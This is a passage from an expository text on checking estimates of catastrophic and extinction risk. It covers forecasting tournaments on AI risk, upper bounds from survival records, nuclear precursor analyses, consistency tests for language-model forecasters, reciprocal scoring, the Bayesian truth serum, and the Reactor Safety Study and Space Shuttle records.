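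Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the extended trend. Combining forecasts helps when people err in opposite directions. If a jar holds 250 marbles and two people guess 230 and 260, the average of their guesses is off by only 5. If they guess 230 and 240, it is off by 15, which is also the average of their individual errors. Nobody can know in advance whether a panel's members will err in opposite directions.

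Both groups erred in the same direction on AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems later achieved. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
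| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the probability of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts', so the results would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four reflect the rapid improvement of large language models, and forecasters who missed that improvement would miss all four. If that improvement alone explained the results, the factor could be as small as 4. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which other AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on tests such as MATH.

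The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They had forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. They had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better results on AI may be partly due to optimism about their own field.

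Even if forecasts of AI progress were fully corrected for being too slow, the two groups would still disagree about extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to do all human work cheaply would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was then 1%. Without that assumption, the same people had given a median of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The follow-up question defined extinction more loosely, but the superforecasters' figure with the assumption was still lower than the experts' figure without it. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what such an AI would do, and none of the 38 questions bears on that directly.

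### What a correlation near zero can show

The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates were more reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

With 38 questions, such a result can rule out a strong relationship but not a moderate one. If 169 people are scored and the true correlation is zero, luck alone will usually produce a value somewhere between −0.15 and 0.15. The accuracy scores are also noisy, and noise shrinks a correlation. If $R$ is the correlation that one would find between the same people's scores on two similar sets of questions, then

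$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R}$$

Suppose $R$ is 0.25, which is not an extreme value for 38 questions that overlap in subject. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and low estimates of risk would then appear as 0.15, which the organisers could easily miss, while one of 0.8 would appear as 0.4, which they would almost certainly have noticed.

More questions would make the correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates more precise, but it would still not measure whether skill carries over. That requires comparing short-run accuracy with long-run accuracy, and nobody yet knows who is accurate about 2100. The correlation could also be about zero even if the skilled forecasters agreed perfectly, for example if the most accurate participants all said 0.5%, while half of the least accurate said almost 0% and the other half said 1%. It would therefore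 help to check whether the most accurate quarter of participants agreed with each other more closely than the least accurate quarter did. Wide disagreement among the most accurate quarter would prove that many accurate short-run forecasters are badly wrong about the long run, though close agreement would not prove them right.

A government choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% has no good reason to prefer either figure based on their accuracy scores. The two groups were equally accurate in the short run, and more accurate forecasters in the tournament did not tend to give higher or lower estimates.

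The next questions come due in 2030. The organisers can then compare each participant's accuracy over two or three years with their accuracy over about eight. This would test whether skill carries over, but only to a somewhat longer horizon. One of the 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still counts extending track records to long-horizon questions as an open problem.

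The same problem arises when language models make the forecasts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) told a model that it was a superforecaster with a strong track record and should minimise its Brier score. Such a model can answer thousands of short-run questions, so researchers can measure its accuracy much more precisely than that of a participant who answered 38. But like a superforecaster, a model with an excellent score on next month's news would have no track record on questions about human extinction.

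## Checks that do not need the event to happen

Analysts can't check estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100 against the outcome this decade, but they can still look for faults in the estimates. A long period without the event can rule out high probabilities, and data on smaller failures can test parts of a model. They can also look for contradictions among one person's probabilities, or pay people to predict one another's answers.

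### What a clean record rules out

Suppose operators have run 20 reactors of a new design for 30 years without a meltdown. If each reactor has the same chance $p$ of a meltdown every year, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ reactor-years without one is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

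Here $n$ is 600, so the limit is 0.5% a year, or 1 in 200. A critic who puts the risk at 2% a year is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of a record with no meltdowns would then have been about 5 in a million. But the record gives little support to designers who claim 1 in 100,000, since the chance of no meltdowns would still be 94% if the risk were 1 in 10,000. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, the 20 reactors would have to run for 15,000 years without a meltdown.

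The 0.5% is the highest risk that is reasonably plausible given the record, so analysts should not report it as the risk itself. It also depends on a judgement about which years are comparable. If the operators switched to a new fuel ten years ago, perhaps only the last 200 reactor-years count, and the limit rises to 1.5%. If an analyst chose this design from many because its record was clean, the limit is too low.

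In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) apply similar reasoning to humans. If humanity faces a constant extinction rate $\mu$ from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, its chance of surviving $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$, so a high rate makes long survival improbable. The table shows the yearly risks that would make humanity's survival to date ten times, or a million times, less likely than it would be under a negligible risk.

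| Start of the record | Ten times less likely | A million times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, 200,000 years ago | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, 315,000 years ago (an older fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals, 588,000 years ago | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Unlike a list of known hazards, these limits cover all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. They can also show that an estimate is too high. If the natural risk were 1% a century, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been about 2 in a billion.

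Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that the limits do not apply to risks our ancestors did not face. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, so the $3/n$ rule gives a limit of nearly 4% a year for extinction by nuclear war. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, so the limit rules out almost none of the estimates people hold. There is no record for AI systems that nobody has built yet.

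### Why survivors may see a misleading record

Tegmark and Bostrom's objection about particle colliders applies even to the limits on natural risks. If a species takes a long time to develop science, its scientists will always look back on a long record of survival, however dangerous their world is.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters. Let $T$ be the time at which a species dies out and $S$ the time at which it first has members who can study its record. Instead of the plain chance of surviving $t$ years, they calculated the chance given that such observers exist:

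$$P(T>t\mid T>S,\mu)$$

In their simplest model, observers appear through one chance event, which is equally likely every year. Even if that event would normally take billions of years, the limit of 1 in 87,000 rises only to about 1 in 53,000. If species typically died out within 1,000 years, a few would still produce scientists first, but nearly all of those would do so within a few thousand years, and their scientists would see a short record. We see a long one, so a high extinction rate remains unlikely.

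The result changes if observers always take a fixed time $\tau$ to develop. The likelihood is then $e^{-\mu(t-\tau)}$, so the first $\tau$ years provide no evidence about $\mu$. If science always took 195,000 years to develop, only the last 5,000 of humanity's 200,000 years would count, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 would rise to about 1 in 2,200. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this model implausible because almost every biological and cultural process involves some chance. They are probably right, but models with many steps in sequence can approximate a fixed time, and we know of only one species that has developed science. The size of the correction therefore depends on a judgement about how intelligence evolves.

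Tegmark and Bostrom's limit on the danger from particle colliders also depends on a comparison between different kinds of trial. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* starts from a limit of 1 in a billion a year for natural catastrophes, including those that cosmic rays might cause. A report by physicists had argued that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as a collider. Dividing by 1,000 gives a limit of 1 in a trillion a year for colliders, which holds only if the physicists were right about that factor.

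An upper limit on a risk can also be very low and still too high to accept. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* multiplies such limits by the number of people who would die. One earlier analysis of the Brookhaven collider put the limit at 2 in 100 million over ten years. With 6 billion people alive, that means up to 120 expected deaths. Nobody would call an ordinary experiment safe if its organisers could promise only that expected deaths would not exceed 120.

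### Near misses at nuclear plants

A plant with no accidents may still have had many smaller failures, which contain information that a count of accidents leaves out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for "precursors", events that could have been the start of a reactor accident. According to *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, NRC staff read the reports that operators must file and screen out the harmless events. For the rest, they use a risk model of the plant to calculate how likely reactor core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. If a component was out of order for some time but nothing else happened, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage during that time.

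An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, though the threshold is higher for some events. It counts as important if the result is at least 1 in 10,000, and as significant if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In July 2024, for example, one of the reactors at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply and shut down automatically, and emergency generators and pumps started. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 4 in a million.

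Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 event reports for 2024. The staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24. They found ten precursors, including one for which the operator had filed no report. There were 74 precursors over the ten years to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began.

Risk can be high even when the count of precursors is low, because some precursors contribute far more than others. Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk from all of them. Hunter therefore also adds up the probabilities, and the sum shows no significant trend. A problem with one type of equipment may not show up in the total, however. Failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors in three years, which equals the highest number in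 the programme's history.

The grades still come from the NRC's models, so mistakes in the models can make the grades wrong. In May 2024 an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee wrongly closed a valve, disabling one of two cooling systems while the other was out of service for maintenance. The operator reopened it four minutes later, and the NRC rated the event as having very low safety significance. The rating may fairly measure the danger during those four minutes, but we cannot infer from it how often operators make such mistakes or how long the next one will last. If a model leaves out some way for both systems to fail together, every grade that depends on those systems will be too low.

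### Why good parts can make a bad whole

Analysts can also test the steps of a model without waiting for something to break. But testing each step separately, however well it is done, doesn't test how the steps combine. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps, and testers find that attackers with AI tools complete each step in half of all trials. If success at each step is independent of success at the others, the whole attack succeeds 1 time in 32. If the same half of the attackers succeed at every step, it succeeds 1 time in 2. Tests of the single steps would give the same results in both cases, but the risk is 16 times higher in the second.

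The parameters in an AI risk model may well be related. For example, in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect an AI system that is good at writing malicious software to be good at avoiding detection too. Most current models still treat their parameters as independent, because estimating the connections takes a lot of work. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten parameters has 45.

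A model may also omit whole scenarios. If it includes correct estimates for only three of ten routes to a disaster, its total is a lower limit on the risk. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods for modelling AI risk may produce such lower limits. A lower limit is good enough for comparing two safety measures that act on the same route, but a regulator who wants to know whether the total risk is acceptable needs an upper limit.

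### Whether the probabilities fit together

Another check needs no data about the world, only several answers from the same person. If an event has a constant, independent probability $p$ each year, the chance that it happens at least once in $n$ years is

$$P_n=1-(1-p)^n$$

A constant risk of 1% a year amounts to 63.4% over 100 years. Someone who gives 1% for next year and 10% for the next century must therefore expect the yearly risk to fall steeply, or has made a mistake. A constant risk that amounts to 10% over a century is only about 0.1% a year. We can use this calculation to find a conflict between the two answers, but not to tell which one is wrong.

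It can also reveal what people have committed themselves to without noticing. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' medians for extinction by AI were 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. If the risk is constant within each period, this implies about 1 in 1,800 a year from 2030 to 2050 and 1 in 2,600 a year afterwards. The superforecasters' medians imply about 1 in 67,000 a year and then 1 in 14,000. So the experts' yearly risk falls after 2050, while the superforecasters' rises almost fivefold. Both patterns are possible, but they call for different explanations. (Because these are group medians, they may not match what any single participant believed.)

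*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* does something similar with the tournament's forecasts about genetically engineered pandemics. It assumes that nobody can yet engineer a pathogen that would cause extinction, and that the risk is constant once somebody can. The superforecasters' answers then imply a yearly extinction risk of 0.00016% from that point on, and the experts' answers imply about 0.023%. Dividing these by each group's yearly probability of an engineered pandemic gives the chance that such a pandemic kills everyone, which is 0.2% for superforecasters and 3.9% for experts. An organiser could show participants these figures, and an expert who found 3.9% absurd would have to change one of the answers used to calculate it.

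People often give probabilities that contradict each other. Offerman et al. (2009), in *Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, asked participants how likely various changes in stock prices were and found that the probabilities did not add up correctly. Correcting for participants' attitudes to risk reduced the problem but did not remove it. In an online experiment reported in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), 72 of 1,479 participants gave logically impossible answers to at least two questions. For example, a participant might say that a number had a 5% chance of being below 100 and a 25% chance of being below 80.

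### Consistent language models

Contradictions are useful for judging forecasts only if they are related to accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues looked for this relationship in language models (*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, 2024), which can answer thousands of related questions without getting tired or remembering their earlier answers.

They took questions from forecasting websites and news articles, all with known answers from after the models' training, and generated logically related questions from them. They then measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives probability $a$ to an event and $b$ to its opposite, the measure is

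$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

which is zero if $a+b=1$. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.010. For 89% and 1% it is about 0.057, although the two sums are equally far from 100%, because the measure treats errors near 0% and 100% as more serious. This makes it more suitable for rare risks than a simple difference would be.

For some of the ten rules, the table gives the correlation across forecasters between inconsistency and Brier score. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

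| Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| The probability of "A or B" fits those of A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule for conditional probabilities was the most informative of these checks. A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the test of opposites and the test of wordings, but fails the conditional rule, because the chance of both events happening should then be 25% (50% times 50%) and the forecaster still says 50%.

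Part of the correlation arises because stronger models do better on many tasks. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The sample of forecasters was small, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the test of opposites on more than half of the questions, where failing meant being at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

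Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a model's forecasts by having it answer related questions and adjusting its answers to reduce the contradictions. The model became more consistent on the rules they had corrected for, but not reliably on the others, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. So inconsistency may help to identify a poor forecaster, but removing it does not teach the forecaster anything about the world. If developers trained models to pass these tests, the tests might stop measuring accuracy altogether. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 further checks built on questions about events up to 2028, which will show whether the relation between consistency and accuracy holds over several years.

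### Paying people to predict one another

Unlike consistency tests, ordinary scoring rules give forecasters a reason to think hard about a question, but they need an outcome. Reciprocal scoring, which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used for its distant questions, replaces the outcome with other people's answers. As Karger and colleagues describe it, organisers recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two groups that do not communicate. Each forecaster then predicts the other group's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions.

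Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the incentive using the idea of a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without talking to each other. If everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, each person's best guess at what the others will say is their own most accurate forecast.

But people can also converge on other answers. Suppose three forecasters must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if they all agree. They might say zero if they were lazy, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious work. All three could win with any of these numbers, and none would gain by switching alone. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one participant will do the work, and everyone expects others who do the work to reach the same result.

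To test the method, they asked members of the public ten questions whose answers would be known a few weeks later, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the outcomes, another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win prizes only by lottery. The table shows the median error of each group's central forecasts on a standardised scale, where a more negative number is better.

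| Basis of the prize | Participants | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 |

The first two groups performed almost equally well, and both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which used each participant's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring by outcomes. The experiment shows that people will work about as hard to match good forecasters as to match reality when those forecasters are close to reality. The superforecasters were a good target here, with a median error of −0.87, but nobody knows whether they are a good target for questions about 2100.

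### When everyone shares the same mistake

Karger and colleagues' mathematical argument makes the same assumption explicit. In their model, each forecaster gets a noisy but unbiased signal of the truth $\theta$, and loses $\alpha(f-\theta)^2$ for being wrong and $\pi(f-\bar f)^2$ for differing from the others' average $\bar f$. Here $f$ is the forecast, $\alpha$ measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and $\pi$ is the size of the prize. Suppose instead that everyone's signal is too high by $b$, perhaps because they all rely on the same flawed study, and one forecaster discovers this. Her best forecast is then

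$$f=\theta+\frac{\pi}{\alpha+\pi}\,b$$

If the prize matters to a forecaster as much as the truth, her estimate will include half of the shared error she knows about, rising to 90% if the prize matters nine times as much. Karger and colleagues want large prizes because they encourage effort, but a larger prize also gives people who notice a shared mistake a stronger reason to repeat it.

Private information creates a related problem. A forecaster who has read an obscure article should ignore it if nobody in the other group will have seen it. The proposed solution is to use large groups. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But if each has a 1% chance, they will all miss it about 60% of the time. For unprecedented risks, the valuable insight may well be one that few people have.

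If organisers today repeated the tournament's question about extinction by AI with reciprocal scoring, participants could also score well by looking up the superforecasters' published median and repeating it. The resulting agreement would not be new evidence. This may be why *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes using such scores only to supplement ordinary accuracy scores.

### The Bayesian truth serum

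Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, offers a method that does not punish people for holding a minority view. Everyone answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. If a share $x$ of people choose an answer and the average prediction was $y$ (a geometric mean), the answer earns

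$$\ln\frac{x}{y}$$

and people can earn further points for accurate predictions.

Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% think it is while 40% know it is not. Most people who get it wrong expect nearly everyone to agree with them, and those who get it right expect many others to make the mistake. The group might therefore predict that 80% will say yes and 20% no. "No" then scores $\ln(0.4/0.2)=0.69$ and "yes" scores $\ln(0.6/0.8)=-0.29$, so the correct answer scores higher even though only a minority gave it.

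People have an incentive to be honest because they use their own opinions as evidence about other people's. Someone who likes a film will usually give a higher estimate of how many people like it than someone who hates it would. She therefore thinks the group as a whole underestimates how many people share her view, so she expects her true opinion to score best. Prelec's proof requires many respondents who would all make the same predictions if they had the same information.

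However, an honest answer can still be wrong. Suppose 10% of a group believe a false theory and the group predicts that only 5% do. The false answer then scores $\ln 2$, or 0.69, the same as the correct answer about Philadelphia. When a minority view is more common than people predict, the method cannot tell whether the minority knows more or is mistaken. We would need to tell these apart to judge whether AI will cause human extinction.

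Questions with known answers can test whether the method makes people more honest. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, mainly asked people whether they recognised certain items. This works as a test because an organiser can include invented items, which nobody could honestly claim to recognise. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* also lists applications to chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting, where researchers can compare answers with the facts.

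### Proposals for AI risk models

Models of AI risk combine most of these difficulties, since they have many parts, depend on expert judgement and concern catastrophes that have not happened. Jackson and colleagues discussed how to validate such models at a workshop with 22 experts and published the results in September 2026. The participants did not agree on a standard of validation that was both achievable and sufficient, but they suggested several partial checks.

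One such check is sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller varies an input over its plausible range to see how much the result changes. If the result hardly changes, an error in that input matters little. In SaferAI's ransomware model, the estimated damage is proportional to the number of criminal groups, which had a plausible range of 1 to 40, so this input alone could change the result by a factor of 40. But a sensitivity analysis covers only the inputs in the model and the ranges that someone thought plausible.

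The workshop also suggested checking whether Shapley values are stable. A Shapley value measures how much one input contributes to a result, by averaging the effect of adding that input across every possible order of adding the inputs. If one panel's answers make the number of criminals the most important input and another panel's make it almost irrelevant, the model is not a reliable guide to what drives the risk. A stable ranking is better, but two panels with the same misconception would also produce one, and Jackson and colleagues accept that stability shows only internal coherence.

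Their proposal for partial validation uses evidence from outside the model. In an uplift study, researchers give some novice hackers access to an AI system, give others none, and compare how well they complete a task. The modellers can then check whether the experts predicted the difference correctly. They must do this before adding the new data to the model, because afterwards the model will match the data whether or not the experts were right. SaferAI's modellers had no data on how much an AI system of a given ability helps an attacker, and such a study would directly test judgements of this kind. It would not show how many criminals will use the system or how defenders will respond.

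Uplift studies may also become the only way to find out what attackers could do without AI. As criminals build AI into their ordinary work, records of real attacks will contain fewer cases without it, and modellers will lose the baseline they use to measure AI's effect.

Jackson and colleagues consider it more manageable to track a model's assumptions. For each parameter, the modellers would record what they had assumed, their evidence for it and how confident they were. Reports of new attacks or data on how people use AI systems could then show which assumptions had become doubtful, and the release of a much more capable AI system would prompt a review. The logic trees at Yucca Mountain already allowed something like this, because after the 1999 aerial survey anyone could see whose estimate of buried volcanoes most needed revision.

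## Estimates made in advance and later compared with events

Enough time has passed to compare some old estimates with what happened, with a few cases for each. Engineers estimated the risk of a core melt before any commercial reactor had suffered one. NASA assumed that Space Shuttles were extremely safe before it lost one. In 1988 and 1997, political experts forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 25 years.

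### How the Reactor Safety Study reached its number

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts in 1957 to estimate the probability of an accident that could kill 3,400 people. The commission put it at around 1 in a million per reactor-year and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact probability.

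The MIT professor Norman Rasmussen and Saul Levine of the commission's staff later led a three-year project to calculate such probabilities (NRC, *The Reactor Safety Study*, 2011). Their team published its final report in 1975. The team estimated the probability of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, by using fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of smaller failures.

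According to the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the team based some of the numbers in its trees on failure records from reactors or similar equipment and others on simplified models. Engineers supplied subjective probabilities for many individual steps. The team analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. It estimated the probability of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5, giving a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

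Nobody could test this estimate against the operating record at the time. Even in 1978, the largest commercial reactors had run for a total of only about 300 reactor-years. By the $3/n$ rule, 300 reactor-years without a core melt give an upper limit of 1% a year, which is 200 times the team's estimate.

### The Lewis committee's criticism

The study drew so much criticism that in 1977 the NRC appointed seven outside reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. The reviewers, who included former critics and former defenders of the study, found the method sound and thought it needed subjective probabilities. They compared engineers' judgements to the odds at a racetrack, which are also subjective and agree closely with the results over many races. The comparison overstates the engineers' reliability, because gamblers see far more races than engineers see failures. The committee made an exception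 for events nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel.

It was much harsher about how the team handled shared failures. Control rods stop the nuclear reaction, and the team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to work. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is $10^{-12}$. If 1% of single failures affect all three, it is $10^{-6}$. The team took the geometric mean of the two:

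$$\sqrt{10^{-12}\times 10^{-6}}=10^{-9}$$

An ordinary average would have given about $5\times10^{-7}$, 500 times as high, and the team had no good reason to prefer one average to the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind".

They also described a check based on an actual failure. During a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, operators had found the emergency shutdown system out of order. This was one failure in 659 reactor-years, or about 0.0015 a year. If operators test the system every month, a fault lasts two weeks on average before they find it. The probability that the system is out of order when the reactor needs it is then about

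$$0.0015\times\frac{2}{52}\approx 6\times 10^{-5}$$

This was four to five times the study's figure. The study's error for the shutdown system as a whole may therefore have been modest, although a single failure is weak evidence.

Other faults in the study pushed the estimate in opposite directions. The team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made the risk look too high. It had also concluded that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk, but the committee was not convinced. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. They were sure that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty by giving a factor of 5, but they could not say what the factor should have been. The NRC then withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary, the part that most policymakers had read.

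### Which meltdowns to count

Since then, commercial reactor cores have melted in three well-known accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares these with the study's estimate in three ways, shown in the first three rows of the table. The other two rows are this reference's additions, and the American one assumes about 100 reactors running for 40 years. The last column gives the chance of at least the number of accidents in each row if the true risk was 1 in 20,000 and accidents are independent.

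| What is counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate | Compared with the estimate | Chance if the estimate was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times | 4% |
| Only the years up to Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times | 2% |
| Only accidents from risks already known | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times | 53% |
| Every reactor that melted | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 times | Not independent |
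| American reactors only | 1 | 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 times | 18% |

So the study was either about right or wrong by a factor of ten, depending on the count. Benjamin and colleagues use the early years because the risk may have been higher before operators had learned from accidents. But a record that stops just after an accident will always show a higher accident rate than one that continues until just before the next. Counting Chernobyl is also questionable because its reactor had a very different design from the two that Rasmussen's team analysed. At Fukushima, three reactors melted down after one tsunami. The study's probability was per reactor, which favours counting all three, but they were not independent tests of it.

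The count of known risks depends most on judgement. Benjamin and colleagues include only Fukushima. They exclude Chernobyl because the operators' errors were beyond the scope of existing risk analyses, and Three Mile Island because the control room had inadequate diagnostic equipment, which Rasmussen's team had not considered. Yet the team had named small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and six months before the Three Mile Island accident the Lewis committee complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to them. The accident began with a minor fault, coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation. One can therefore argue that Rasmussen's team ranked the dangers well but got the arithmetic wrong. In any case, people who live near a reactor face the whole risk, including the part that analysts overlooked.

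Even if everyone agreed to count three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, the record would be consistent with a wide range of risks. The probability of exactly three accidents is 3.3% if the risk is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and 3.9% if it is 1 in 2,000. These two values differ by a factor of ten, yet the record fits them almost equally well, and it fits some values between them better.

### Whether reactor assessments deserve confidence

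Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis committee, questioned in a footnote whether anyone could use the method to show, with high confidence, that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. In a paper announced in INRAG's *Empires built on sand*, John Downer and M. V. Ramana examine experts' claims to knowledge about catastrophic reactor accidents. They argue that reactor safety assessments, which they call fundamentally implausible, cannot support the confidence placed in them.

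This view gets some support from the Lewis committee, which accepted that analysts can never list every possible sequence of failures, so any such calculation remains open to doubt. Such omissions matter most when the estimate is very small, as do the flawed arguments that Ord and colleagues describe.

Defenders of the study had replied to the Lewis committee long before. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article named after the study's report number, compares the prediction with experience from American light-water reactors, from light-water reactors worldwide, and from the worldwide group plus the US Navy's reactors. It cites an industry research institute's conclusion that the study may have understated its uncertainty, but not necessarily "greatly". It also argues that the estimate of 1 in 20,000 could not be too low.

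The second claim looks doubtful after Chernobyl and Fukushima. The first has held up better, because the later worldwide rate of 1 in 5,000 lies just inside the range Rasmussen's team gave. But that range could have been wide enough by luck. In 1975 nobody had a record of similar assessments to show that a factor of 5 was enough, so this outcome doesn't answer Downer and Ramana's argument.

### The Space Shuttle

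In January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and NASA's management the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

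The disagreement was partly about which past flights were comparable. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and said the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

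He also used his own judgement to estimate the main engines' failure risk. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of the failures in the first half. Engineers seemed to have fixed many of the causes, but he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and NASA's management 1 in 100,000.

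NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The table shows how well this record fits four possible levels of risk, assuming the risk was the same on every flight. The figures of 1 in 35 and 1 in 1,000 come from earlier analyses listed by Benjamin and colleagues. The 1 in 1,000 figure is the more pessimistic end of one analysis's range.

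| Risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of exactly two losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 16% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.4 | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 0.001 | 0.00009% |

For small risks, the ratio between the chances of $k$ losses in $n$ flights under two estimates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is approximately

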